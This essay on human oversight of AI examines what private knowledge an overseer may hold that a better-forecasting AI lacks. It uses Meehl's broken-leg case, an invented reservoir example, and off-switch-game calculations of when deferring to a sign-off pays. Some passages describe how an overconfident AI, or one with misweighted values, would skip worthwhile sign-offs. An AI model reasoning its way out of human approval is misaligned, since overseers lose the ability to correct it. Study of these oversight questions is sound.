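# What a human overseer may still know that a more foresighted AI does not

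## What can an overseer know that a better forecaster does not?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence often takes the form of an approval step. An AI system proposes an action, and a person, the overseer, must approve, refuse or correct it. The overseer's yes or no is the sign-off, and the system acts only after a yes. This arrangement is easy to defend while people judge the consequences of an action better than the system does. Once the AI is the better forecaster, the arrangement needs a more careful defence, because the overseer then seems to be checking a good forecast against a worse one.

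Foresight is skill at predicting what follows from an action, given the facts one has. A skilled forecaster can lack relevant facts that a less skilled one has. A navigation program that computes routes without error will still send a driver to a bridge that closed this morning if it has received no report of the closure. A passenger who is bad at reading maps but drove past the barrier an hour ago has the missing fact. This is private knowledge, which in oversight means a fact that bears on the decision and that the overseer has but the AI does not.

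Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, points out that someone who adopts a weather forecaster's opinion relies on both her information and her judgement, meaning the way she forms opinions from that information. A drunk forecaster may have all the data and misread it, while an excellent one may not know that her listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. If the excellent forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5 percent, Elga's answer is that the listener should believe roughly what she would believe if she knew about the seeding, rather than accept her figure or ignore her forecast. Similarly, an overseer who knows something that the AI does not has a reason to want the AI's forecast redone with that fact included, but this alone is not a reason to prefer the overseer's own forecast.

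Even an AI with perfect foresight could lack evidence that its overseer has. The philosopher David Lewis held that people should match their beliefs to the objective chances of events, and no probabilistic forecast could be better than the chances themselves. But as Gallow's *Local and Global Deference* states the rule, it does not apply to someone with an extraordinary form of evidence, such as a reliable tip about how the event turns out. The paper also suggests that, in a wide variety of cases, learning something an expert already has as evidence should not end one's reliance on that expert. So if the AI has already taken a fact into account, the overseer's knowledge of it is redundant and gives no ground for departing from the AI's forecast.

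### The broken leg

The best-known example of a missing fact comes from *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl's book about whether clinicians or statistical formulas predict human behaviour better. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells it. According to an actuarial table, a certain Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. An observer who knows about the leg will put the chance that he goes near zero, while the table still gives 90 percent.

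The 90 percent is right over all Fridays. As Recht describes Meehl's problem, a formula predicts from the recorded data about a case, so it must give the same prediction for any two cases with the same data. If the record has no entry for injuries, a Friday with a broken leg looks identical to a Friday without one, and the best the formula can do is give both the average for the group. Another thousand Fridays of data would make that average more exact but would not separate the two.

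Meehl concluded that a formula would never do worse than a clinician given the same data, and he did not tell the story to defend clinicians. He wanted somebody to count how often clinicians are right when they say that a patient is different. The broken leg shows that a person can know a decisive fact that a better predictor lacks, but it leaves open how often people are right when they think they know one.

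*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) gives everyday equivalents of the broken leg for forecasters: a supply shortage, a recent change of trend and a planned promotion. The "Broken Leg" condition in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) is a formal version of Meehl's case. It holds if the human sometimes rightly detects what the algorithm missed, and sometimes rightly dismisses its false alarm. It can hold even if the algorithm does better overall at both tasks. The condition is also wider than Meehl's story, because it depends only on who was right. A physician who had heard about the leg meets it, but so does one who made a lucky guess.

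A narrower definition, in terms of information, is more useful here. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) defines an expert's private information as information that may bear on the outcome and that the expert may observe, but that never enters the algorithm's data, such as what a patient tells a doctor in conversation. The paper gives an example in which the expert has such information and still predicts worse. The outcome depends on two quantities. The algorithm receives only one of them and uses it precisely. The expert sees both, but registers only whether each is high or low, and adds some random error of her own. The algorithm can be much more accurate, yet the expert's crude forecast still contains some information about the second quantity, which no algorithm could extract from the first. Comparing their accuracy therefore cannot settle whether the expert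 knows something the algorithm does not.

Human decisions can also depend on things that an algorithm cannot see but that are not knowledge. Alur and colleagues mention a finding by Eren and Mocan that judges gave juveniles longer sentences after the Louisiana State University football team unexpectedly lost. A sentencing formula would not have included the team's results, and leaving them out would not have made it worse.

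Researchers who study complementarity, where a person and an AI together outperform either alone, make a similar distinction between facts and skill. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) treats a difference in available information as a potential source of complementarity in its own right. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) discusses an earlier model based on differences in information and capability.

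### The reservoir

An invented case shows what such facts might look like. An AI manages a reservoir above a valley. It reads the rain gauges and river levels and predicts floods better than the duty engineer, who must approve its larger actions. One winter evening it proposes to open a low gate in the dam to make room for a coming storm. Once the gate is open, nobody can close it for weeks. The engineer can't predict the rainfall any better than the AI, but she may know any of four other things.

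The overseer may know that the gate jams in frost. She has worked it for many winters and can tell from the sound of the motor whether it will travel all the way. If asked for her rule, she could say little more than that the gate sticks when it is cold. This is tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully state. It is part of the local knowledge that the economist Friedrich Hayek and the philosopher Michael Polanyi made famous. A gate stuck halfway would release less water than the AI's plan assumes, so the flood forecast would be wrong however good its hydrology.

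She may have promised a village downstream, in person and without writing it down, that someone will telephone before any large release. This is an unrecorded commitment, a promise or understanding between people that no document or data source shows. It changes what the release would do, though not the height of the river, because villagers who count on a call will leave their animals on the low meadow until it comes.

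An overseer's private knowledge can give her reason to approve an AI's proposal as well as reason to object. For example, if the AI proposes releasing water from a reservoir, she may already plan to drain it next month to repair an inlet, and have told no one. Her plan is a reason to approve the release, since she was going to give up the stored water anyway.

Lastly, the overseer may know about other people's plans. Suppose the foreman of a neighbouring crew told her at lunch that the crew would be working in the riverbed tonight. Releasing the water, which otherwise seemed sensible, would then be lethal, and the obvious choice is to get the crew out first or wait until morning.

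Some of these facts matter more to the choice than others. The usual measure is the value of information, which is how much better a decision turns out, on average, when somebody knows a fact before making it. If the crew were working a kilometre from the water, the engineer would still know something that the AI did not, but that knowledge would not improve this decision.

Two words describe what may happen next. If the engineer decides against the AI's recommendation, her decision is an override. If the AI leaves the matter to her instead of acting on its own estimate, that is deference. (Elga and Gallow use the second word differently, for a person's adopting an adviser's probabilities.)

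Besides foresight, the AI has situational knowledge, which is what it knows of the particular people, places, records and events around its task. The term is unrelated here to "situational awareness", which in AI safety often refers to a model's awareness that someone is testing it. The reservoir AI has excellent foresight about water but little situational knowledge of the valley. If its makers trained a successor on the histories of ten thousand more rivers, the successor would forecast floods better but still know nothing of the crew. If they instead connected the existing model to the engineer's messages, it might learn about the crew within minutes without becoming any better at forecasting.

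### Why the AI lacks the fact

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that when people have information that an algorithm's training data does not encode, there is reason to believe that no learning algorithm, however sophisticated, can remove the need for human expertise. This holds for as long as the algorithm cannot get the information, which depends on why the AI lacks it. There are at least four possible reasons, each with a different remedy.

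Often the AI lacks a fact because nobody has recorded it, as with the promise on the doorstep and the sound of the motor. A microphone on the gate, a habit of noting promises, or a direct question to the engineer could put such facts on record. What can be recorded has changed a great deal since Meehl wrote. He accepted that a clinician might have to watch a patient's face and write down what it showed before any formula could use it, and in 1986 he still remarked that computers barely recognised printed characters. Language models can now process detailed electronic health records, and Recht observes that the definition of "machine-readable" grows larger every day. A fact that is unrecorded now may therefore be recorded later, although knowledge that a person cannot put into words is harder to capture than a promise.

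A record may also exist where the AI has no access to it. The crew's shift is on a rota stored on the neighbouring district's computer. To read it, the AI needs a connection and permission, which confidentiality, the law or the rota's owner may prevent it from getting. A new sensor or a better model would not help much. People can close a gap like this in an afternoon or deliberately keep it open for years.

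In other cases the AI has the fact and does not see that it matters. Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* describes a robot, R1, which learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but does not work out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along. A current AI is unlikely to make so crude an error, but it might have, among thousands of maintenance entries, one line saying that a fitter freed the gate with steam on a January morning, and never connect it with tonight's temperature. The engineer's advantage in such a case is that she sees the connection. Better reasoning would close the gap, and so would a word from her about where to look. Seeing what follows from known facts is part of foresight, so this is the gap that a stronger forecaster is most likely to close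 without any new access to the valley.

Finally, the fact may not be settled yet because someone still has to decide. Suppose the engineer has not made up her mind about draining the reservoir. No archive or sensor could provide the answer, and she does not know it yet either, though she will be the first to know. The AI can wait or ask her, and asking may prompt her to decide. It can also predict her choice, perhaps with a digital twin, a model built from one person's past answers or records to predict that person's further answers. Such a prediction might be very good, but she could still make it wrong by deciding otherwise.

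These reasons do not correspond one to one with the four things the engineer may know, and an AI can lack the same fact for each reason in turn over a single day. At noon the foreman has not chosen between the riverbed and the road, so the AI has to wait. At two he has chosen the riverbed and told only the engineer, so the AI has to ask. By four the job is on the district's rota, and the AI needs access to it. At six the AI receives a copy of the rota in a batch of routine attachments, where nothing links it to the gate, and better reasoning would let it make the connection. Before six, better reasoning could have produced at most a good guess.

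## How much is private knowledge worth to a decision?

An overseer's private knowledge can improve a decision only by changing it. The value of her sign-off therefore depends on how often the AI would choose wrongly without it and how bad those mistakes would be.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI has reason to let a person switch it off. In the game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot moves first. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or defer by announcing its proposed action and waiting for the human's sign-off. If it defers, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

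The payoffs depend on U, the value of the action to the human, counting all its consequences. Acting yields U, whether that is good or bad, and switching off yields 0. Waiting yields U if the human agrees to the action and 0 if she does not. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting is then worth 4 on average. A rational human, meaning one who always picks the better option, will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 7. The difference of 3 comes from the harm she prevents, a loss of 10 in 30 percent of cases. If the two probabilities were reversed, a robot left to itself would switch off, and waiting would again gain 3, this time from good actions the robot would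 have missed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the better of the other two choices, whatever the robot believes. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Even a robot that is almost sure of its plan loses nothing by waiting, because the human will stop it only when the plan is bad.

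The proof resembles an older theorem about evidence. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it, and Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had anticipated his argument (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). In the off-switch game, the human's answer is free evidence about whether U is above or below zero. If she pressed the switch at random, her answer would provide no evidence, and waiting for it would yield a mixture of acting and switching off, which cannot beat the better of the two. Waiting also gains nothing if the robot already knows U, since a rational human then makes the choice the robot would have made anyway.

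In the original game, only the human knows her preferences, which she cannot write down in full. The crew's presence in the riverbed is a different kind of private knowledge, a fact about the world. The mathematics is the same for both because it uses only U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knew the human's preferences exactly could still choose a disastrous course if it lacked a key fact that she knew.

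The game is less realistic in assuming that the human knows the action's true value, since knowing that takes foresight as well as facts. An engineer who cannot forecast the river does not know the value of releasing water. She knows one relevant fact and may misjudge how much it matters.

### How the gain shrinks with uncertainty

The size of the gain depends on the shape of the robot's uncertainty. The easiest case is a normal distribution, or bell curve, defined by two numbers. The mean, m, is the robot's best estimate of U. The standard deviation, s, measures how far the true value typically lies from that estimate.

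Decision analysts have long had a formula for the average of a normally distributed quantity when somebody replaces every negative value with zero, which is just what a rational human does for the robot. Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, trace it to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in the 1960s. Without asking, the robot could get m if m is positive, or 0 by switching off. Subtracting the larger of these leaves:

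gain from asking = s·φ(m/s) − |m|·Φ(−|m|/s)

Here |m| is the absolute value of m. φ(x) is the height at x of the standard normal bell curve, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(x) is the area under that curve to the left of x, which is the probability that a standard normal quantity falls below x. So Φ(−|m|/s) is the probability that the robot's own choice would be wrong.

If m = 1, the robot would act if left to itself. With s = 2, the formula puts the gain from asking at 2 × 0.352 − 1 × 0.309, or about 0.40. Halving the uncertainty to s = 1 reduces the gain to about 0.083, roughly a fifth as much. Halving it again to s = 0.5 reduces the gain to about 0.004, a twentieth as much again. The gain from asking therefore falls much faster than the uncertainty.

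The value of the overseer's private knowledge falls so fast because harmful actions become both rarer and less harmful. The chance that the action is harmful, and that the human would therefore stop it, falls from 31 percent to 16 percent to 2 percent. The average loss from a harmful action falls from about 1.3 to 0.2. At that point the overseer may still know a good deal that the AI does not, but this knowledge will hardly ever change what the AI ought to do.

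Only uncertainty that the overseer can resolve counts towards s. If she and the AI are equally unsure how much rain will fall, asking her doesn't reduce that uncertainty, and the gain comes only from what she knows about the gate or the valley.

### When the overseer makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a human who sometimes chooses wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. For a robot with normally distributed beliefs, they showed that the gain from asking becomes:

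gain from asking = s²·R − |m|·C

C is the probability that the human overrules what the robot would have done. R is the average rate at which her probability of approving an action rises with the action's value, so it measures how strongly her answers track the truth. The first term is what the robot gains from her knowledge, and the second, |m|·C, is what it would lose if her corrections came at random. For a human who never errs, the two terms become those of the earlier formula.

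The gain can now be negative. If the robot is nearly certain, s² is tiny and almost nothing offsets the harm from mistaken corrections. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and a toddler would struggle to recognise a fault in its driving, let alone respond sensibly, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

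Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, rebuilt the game so that the robot has to learn what the human wants. The human first sends a message listing her choices between pairs of options, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers. From these the robot estimates how much she values each option and how uncertain that estimate is. It then acts, does nothing or defers to her. She is boundedly rational, meaning she chooses sensibly within the limits of her abilities. In the paper's main version, random noise disturbs her comparisons, so she easily confuses two options of similar value but seldom mistakes a terrible one for a good one.

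In these results, deferring to a rational human is the best choice for an uncertain robot and no worse than the alternatives for a certain one. If the human errs, a certain robot should never defer, and an uncertain one has to work out whether her knowledge outweighs her mistakes.

Their formula also shows how much human error reduces the gain from asking. As before, the value of doing nothing is 0 and m is 1, but the human's comparison is now off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. At s = 2 the gain falls from 0.40 to 0.32, so her knowledge is still well worth having. At s = 1 it falls from 0.083 to −0.02, and at s = 0.5 from 0.004 to −0.13. Her errors are the same size in each case, but a better-informed robot proposes very few bad actions for her to stop, and she still stops some good ones by mistake.

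An AI can also fail to ask because it does not represent its own uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A version that kept only its best estimate of the human's values never deferred to her, however weak the evidence for that estimate. Versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred to her.

### A rare disaster

On nearly every evening the riverbed is empty and a release does a modest amount of good, but very occasionally a crew is at work there and the release is lethal, so a bell curve describes the reservoir poorly. Suppose a safe release gains 1 and a lethal one loses 500, and that in 1 of every 1,000 releases the AI proposes, there is a crew it doesn't know about. These numbers are illustrative, and 500 is not an estimate of what lives are worth.

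Releasing without asking is worth 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 500, or 0.499 on average. An overseer who always knew about the crew, and never refused a safe release, would raise this to 0.999. Perfect knowledge of the riverbed is therefore worth 0.5 per decision, about as much as the release itself. The bell-curve formula would give about 6 for the same mean and standard deviation. Lee and colleagues warn that the formula can be misleading when values are not normally distributed, and here one unlikely outcome accounts for almost all of the spread.

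Now suppose that the engineer catches 60 percent of the dangers and wrongly refuses 10 percent of the safe releases. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out what waiting is worth for beliefs of any shape and any pattern of human error. The value of waiting is the chance that the action is good, times the chance that the human approves it, times the average gain, minus the chance that it is bad, times the chance that she approves it anyway, times the average loss. (Benavoli and colleagues object that this paper models an irrational person as someone who deliberately picks the worse option. With only two options, though, any mistake is a choice of the worse one, so the sum is the same.)

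Waiting for the engineer's sign-off is worth 0.999 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.001 × 0.4 × 500, or about 0.70. Releasing without asking is worth 0.499, so her sign-off adds about 0.20, even though she misses four dangers in ten.

Suppose the AI then gains access to the work rotas of most crews in the valley. It no longer proposes a release when a rota shows people in the riverbed. The share of its remaining proposals that carry a hidden danger falls to 1 in 10,000, while the engineer is as good as she was before.

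| Average value per proposed release | Hidden danger 1 in 1,000 | Hidden danger 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Release without asking | 0.499 | 0.950 |
| Ask an overseer who never errs | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Ask the engineer | 0.699 | 0.880 |
| Gain from asking the engineer | +0.20 | −0.07 |

Out of a million proposals, 1,000 would be lethal at the higher level of danger. The engineer stops 600 of them, which saves 300,000, but she also refuses 99,900 safe releases, which loses 99,900. At the lower level, only 100 would be lethal. She stops 60 of those, which saves 30,000, but she still refuses about 100,000 safe releases. The harm she prevents falls by nine-tenths, while the loss from her false alarms barely changes. The two are equal when the hidden danger is about 1 in 3,000.

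The same arithmetic applies when weather forecasters decide whether to issue warnings. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives a condition under which heeding warnings is better than never taking precautions. For the reservoir, the share of dangers the engineer catches, divided by the share of safe releases she refuses, must exceed the odds against danger divided by 500. Her ratio is 60 to 10, or 6. That is enough when the chance of danger is 1 in 1,000, which requires a ratio of about 2, but not when it is 1 in 10,000, which requires about 20.

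At the lower level of danger, catching more crews would not be enough, because even catching every one would only raise her ratio to 10. Refusing fewer than 3 percent of the safe releases would be enough, even if she caught no more crews than she does now. Stephenson finds more generally that as an event gets rarer, the average loss depends less on how many events a warning system catches and more on how often it raises a false alarm.

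The figure is negative because the reservoir AI must obey the engineer's answer. This is consistent with Good's theorem that free evidence never hurts, which assumes that the agent makes its own decision after seeing the evidence. At a danger of 1 in 10,000, only about 1 in 1,700 of the engineer's refusals concerns a release that would have been lethal. That is below 1 in 501, the danger under which a release is worth making. An AI free to treat her refusal as advice would therefore go ahead whatever she said, so asking would neither help nor hurt.

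An overseer does not always become less useful when the AI has better information. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out when a doctor should order an imperfect test, and *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) explains their two thresholds. The test is useful only when the probability of disease lies between them, because below the lower threshold even a positive result would not justify treatment, and above the upper one even a negative result would not justify withholding it.

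The engineer's approval is useful when the danger is between about 1 in 3,000 and about 1 in 220. Above 1 in 220, the danger is so great that the AI should not release the water even if she approves. Her approval is worth most at 1 in 501, where releasing and not releasing are equally good on average. So if the AI started with very poor information about the riverbed, learning more would at first make her approval more valuable, because her answer could then determine whether the AI should release the water.

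The range also depends heavily on the weight given to the harm. If a lethal release counted as a loss of 5,000, the break-even point would move to about 1 in 30,000, and asking the engineer would again gain about 0.20 at a danger of 1 in 10,000. People disagree widely about such weights. De Rooij and colleagues report that, according to calculations, treating for tuberculosis becomes worthwhile when the probability of disease reaches around 2 to 3 percent, while most physicians say they would not treat below 20 to 50 percent. One explanation they offer is that clinicians give more weight to harm they cause by treating than to harm they allow by not treating.

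Maximising the average may also be the wrong goal. In Stephenson's worked example, a false-alarm rate of 8 percent gave the lowest average loss, but a rate of 23 percent gave the best protection against very large total losses. If the chance of a hidden danger is 1 in 10,000, the engineer's sign-off reduces lethal releases to 1 in 25,000, at an average loss of 0.07 per proposal. A water authority could reasonably accept that loss, much as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

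### What the sums assume

All of these calculations assume the AI's probabilities are right. Suppose the AI puts the hidden danger at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000. It will stop asking, expecting to save 0.07 per decision, but will lose 0.20 instead. This mistake is easy to make because the AI has to estimate how often something is true when it has no record of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be of little use. In a version of their game where the robot receives a noisy signal of the human's preferences, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted.

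The calculations also assume that the AI shares the human's aims. If the AI counted a lethal release as a loss of 50 instead of 500, it would conclude that, at a danger of 1 in 1,000, asking the engineer loses 0.07, whereas by the human's values it gains 0.20. The AI could therefore skip a worthwhile sign-off even if all its probabilities were correct.

These examples also assume that asking carries no penalty and causes no delay. But a storm may do damage before the engineer finishes her dinner, and if the loss from waiting exceeded 0.20, asking her would be a mistake even at the higher level of danger. A smaller loss narrows the range in which asking is worthwhile. At 0.1 per request, the break-even point moves from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 1,500. In the game of Benavoli and colleagues, once communication carries a penalty, a robot that is certain of the human's values should never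 defer, even to a rational human.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, sets an explicit penalty for asking in a game where each side knows something the other does not. A warehouse robot has detected a failing shelf bracket and must decide whether to consult the floor operator before reaching for an item. The penalty for asking is 100, and a refusal would avoid a harm of 840. If the two have agreed on what a request means, asking is worthwhile when the chance that the operator would object exceeds 100/840, or about 12 percent. The rarity of bad brackets does not affect this threshold, because the robot asks only when it has found one. The reservoir AI cannot tell which evenings are dangerous, so it has to ask on all of them, and asking becomes less worthwhile the rarer the dangerous evenings are.

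Finally, each calculation covers a single decision with a single source of information. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of steps at which an AI can act or ask, and recovers the original as a special case. In a series, an answer can also help the AI with later decisions, a benefit that a one-off calculation leaves out. Other sources of information can reduce the value of asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that, in their game, the robot can learn what the action is worth only from the human's use of the switch. If the AI could find out about the crew from a rota or a camera before acting, the engineer's sign-off would be worth only what it added to that information.

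## Can an AI learn the local knowledge people cannot put into words?

An AI that must ask an engineer about a gate is much like a planning board that must ask a factory about its machines. In the 1930s and 1940s, economists argued over whether such boards could run an economy as well as markets do. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But the panel would still lack "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", which is scattered among everyone who works and trades. One person knows of a machine that stands idle for part of the day, another knows of surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies, and a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty.

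Hayek gave two reasons why planners could not simply collect this knowledge. They would receive it as statistics, which leave out differences in location, quality and other details that may matter to a particular decision. Circumstances also change from day to day, so somebody has to use the knowledge promptly. He concluded that these decisions belong with the "man on the spot", but he allowed that local knowledge could also be used if decisions "are made with his active coöperation". This fairly describes a sign-off, in which somebody else draws up the plan and the person on the spot contributes what only she knows.

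Michael Polanyi made a different point in 1966 when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) explains that experts often cannot fully state the knowledge behind their own decisions. The knowledge in Hayek's examples, by contrast, can be put into words. The owner of the idle machine could describe it in one sentence to anyone who asked.

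### Skill, unrecorded facts and news

People use "local knowledge" and "tacit knowledge" to mean at least three things, and an AI would have to acquire each in a different way.

One kind of local knowledge is skill that a person cannot put into words, such as the engineer's ability to tell from the sound of the motor how far the gate has travelled. An AI could still learn this skill without her explanation if somebody recorded the motor many times and noted how far the gate travelled each time. An apprentice can likewise learn by watching a master who explains badly.

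Another is a fact that nobody bothered to write down. Suppose the engineer once saw a contractor fit the gate with a seal of a different make. She could tell the AI this in ten seconds if it asked, but it would have to think of the specific question or ask one broad enough to bring the answer out.

The last is a fact that changes too fast to report, such as whether a tree trunk is lying against the gate at this moment. A note written at five o'clock may be wrong by six. The AI needs a camera or a faster connection to keep track of such facts. Whoever is closest has the advantage, so an AI with enough sensors may well be better informed than an engineer who is at home.

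Hayek's objection to statistics is also somewhat weaker now. A planner in 1945 needed totals because no office could read every clerk's notes. A language model can read the notes, including details that a total would leave out, but only if the clerk wrote them down.

### The café and its headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, turn Hayek's argument into a mathematical model and ask what AI does to it. They quote his sentence about leaving decisions to the person on the spot but omit its clause about active cooperation. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might, for example, each run a café in a franchise. The café is one asset, and the manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood is another. The café produces nothing for a group unless somebody in the group has that knowledge. At first the knowledge is inalienable, meaning that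 the manager cannot transfer it to anyone else.

Each party decides how much effort to invest before they divide the proceeds, and no contract can specify the effort in advance. They divide the proceeds using the Shapley value, which gives each party the amount it would add by joining the business, averaged over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. Each manager can work alone or with headquarters, but the managers cannot work together without headquarters.

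Suppose a manager's study of local tastes would raise her café's earnings by 100, whether or not headquarters is involved. If she owns the café, she adds the 100 whatever the order of arrival, so she receives all of it. If headquarters owns the café, she adds the 100 only in the half of the possible orders where she arrives after headquarters, so she receives 50. She will put in less effort for 50 than for 100, while headquarters has the same incentives in both cases. The business as a whole therefore does better if she owns the café, and in this theory the owner controls whatever the contracts leave open. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig thus derive Hayek's conclusion that control should rest with the person whose knowledge cannot be transferred.

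They then suppose that AI makes the knowledge transferable. It can do this by digitising records, extracting know-how from transcripts and other traces of people's work, and finding patterns that no person could list. Headquarters can now own both the café and the knowledge needed to run it, and can coordinate one café with the other. Before, headquarters could not coordinate them when only one manager was present, because the second café was useless without its own manager's knowledge.

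Two numbers decide whether central ownership is now better. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which joint direction raises the value of a manager's effort. The autonomy parameter, α, is the share of that value, without coordination, that a manager could achieve alone. Central ownership is certain to be better if:

λ > 1 + 3α

The condition comes from the manager's incentives. Apart from a term that is the same in both arrangements, the reward for her effort is proportional to λ/6 under central ownership and to 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership. Multiplying both by 6 gives the two sides of the inequality. Headquarters always has at least as strong an incentive under central ownership, so its effort never favors local ownership. If a manager could achieve half the value alone, the condition holds only if coordination multiplies the value of her effort by more than 2.5. If she could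 achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough. Central ownership may be better even when the condition fails, because the condition ignores what headquarters adds by working harder.

Headquarters must also be able to process the information it receives. In a version with many cafés, if headquarters can process information from only a tenth of them, the multiplier has to be ten times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI also helps with this, since it can consider far more information at once than a person can.

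Computers were using some local knowledge long before language models. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to give out free samples, based on live forecasts of customer traffic. The number of people walking past a shop is the kind of passing circumstance Hayek had in mind, and a shop needed only a till and a telephone line to report it.

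Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some knowledge will be hard to codify, such as knowledge of rare situations with little data, facial expressions and tones of voice, and unusual personal preferences. They expect AI to make progress on these too. They also point out that even an economy run entirely by AI would leave some decisions to local systems, because signals take time to travel. A rover on Mars, for example, cannot wait for instructions from Earth before it avoids a rock. This delay is a reason to decide on the spot, but it doesn't require a human to make the decision.

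The model is about who owns assets and how hard people work, so it applies only partly to oversight. An engineer who approves releases from a dam does not own it, and her pay may not depend on how much she knows about it. Still, the model reveals a problem that we would miss if we only compared what each party knows. If headquarters learns the neighbourhood's tastes from the manager and then takes over her decisions, she has less reason to notice when those tastes change. Similarly, an AI that has learned everything an overseer knows may still need her, or somebody like her, to keep learning as conditions change.

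In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published discussion of the paper, Goldfarb objects that knowledge can also flow from the centre to local businesses. A franchise's headquarters has much tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions already follow procedures in the franchise manual. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge transferable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large chain, and might no longer need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this possibility but think the advantages of coordination will still favour the centre when the parts of a business depend heavily on one another.

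The disagreement is about who gains control, and both sides assume that AI can make tacit knowledge transferable. An engineer overseeing an AI would welcome knowledge flowing from the AI to her, because she could use what it knows about floods to judge its proposals better. This would improve her foresight, but it would not keep what she knows private.

### Learning skill from examples

The best-known evidence that AI can pick up skill from experienced workers comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant at different times, which let the researchers compare agents who already had it with agents who did not. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15 percent on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and did better work. The most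 experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Their 2023 draft, based on nearly the same number of agents, put the gain for novices and less skilled agents at 34 percent.

We would expect this pattern if the assistant had learned the best agents' methods and passed them on, since the best agents have little to gain from their own methods. According to *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), AI firms building such assistants often ask a client for recordings of its top performers, and the training data may mark which transcripts came from them. But the pattern does not prove that the assistant transferred skill, because any competent adviser would help beginners most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues called their evidence on this point "suggestive".

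A newer field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba had less encouraging results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that AI can improve agents' interactions with customers without helping them resolve problems any better, and that it can disrupt the work of the best agents. An assistant may learn how good agents talk without learning how they solve problems.

Cho and colleagues tested extraction more directly, by comparing what experts do with what they say they do. An earlier study had interviewed four expert mathematics tutors about how they respond to a pupil's mistake and condensed their answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o 320 short tutoring conversations, each with a novice's and an expert's reply to the same mistake, and asked it to write a guide to how the experts think. They then gave people who had never tutored mathematics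 one of the two guides each, and compared their replies with those of experts on a ten-point scale.

Without a guide, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts. The gap fell to 0.43 with the guide from the interviews, and disappeared with the guide GPT-4o drew from the conversations. GPT-4o had apparently learned something from the experts' behaviour that they had not described in the interviews, as Polanyi would have predicted.

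It revealed something fairly modest, though. Novices with GPT-4o's guide wrote more caring replies than novices with the interview guide, but not significantly more useful ones. GPT-4o's guide told them to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, which any tutor could have put into words. The interviewed tutors had mentioned encouragement, but only as one of ten possible strategies, and they had not conveyed how much it mattered in practice. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself. Its replies scored about as well overall with general tips from a college's tutor-training page as with the guide drawn from the conversations, although the replies written with the tips were less useful. GPT-4o also did the scoring, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of eight experienced tutors.

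The result depended on the strength of the model and the number of examples. When Cho and colleagues repeated the work with Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model from 2024, the extracted guides did not help. With GPT-4o, the results were unstable with a handful of conversations but good with a larger sample.

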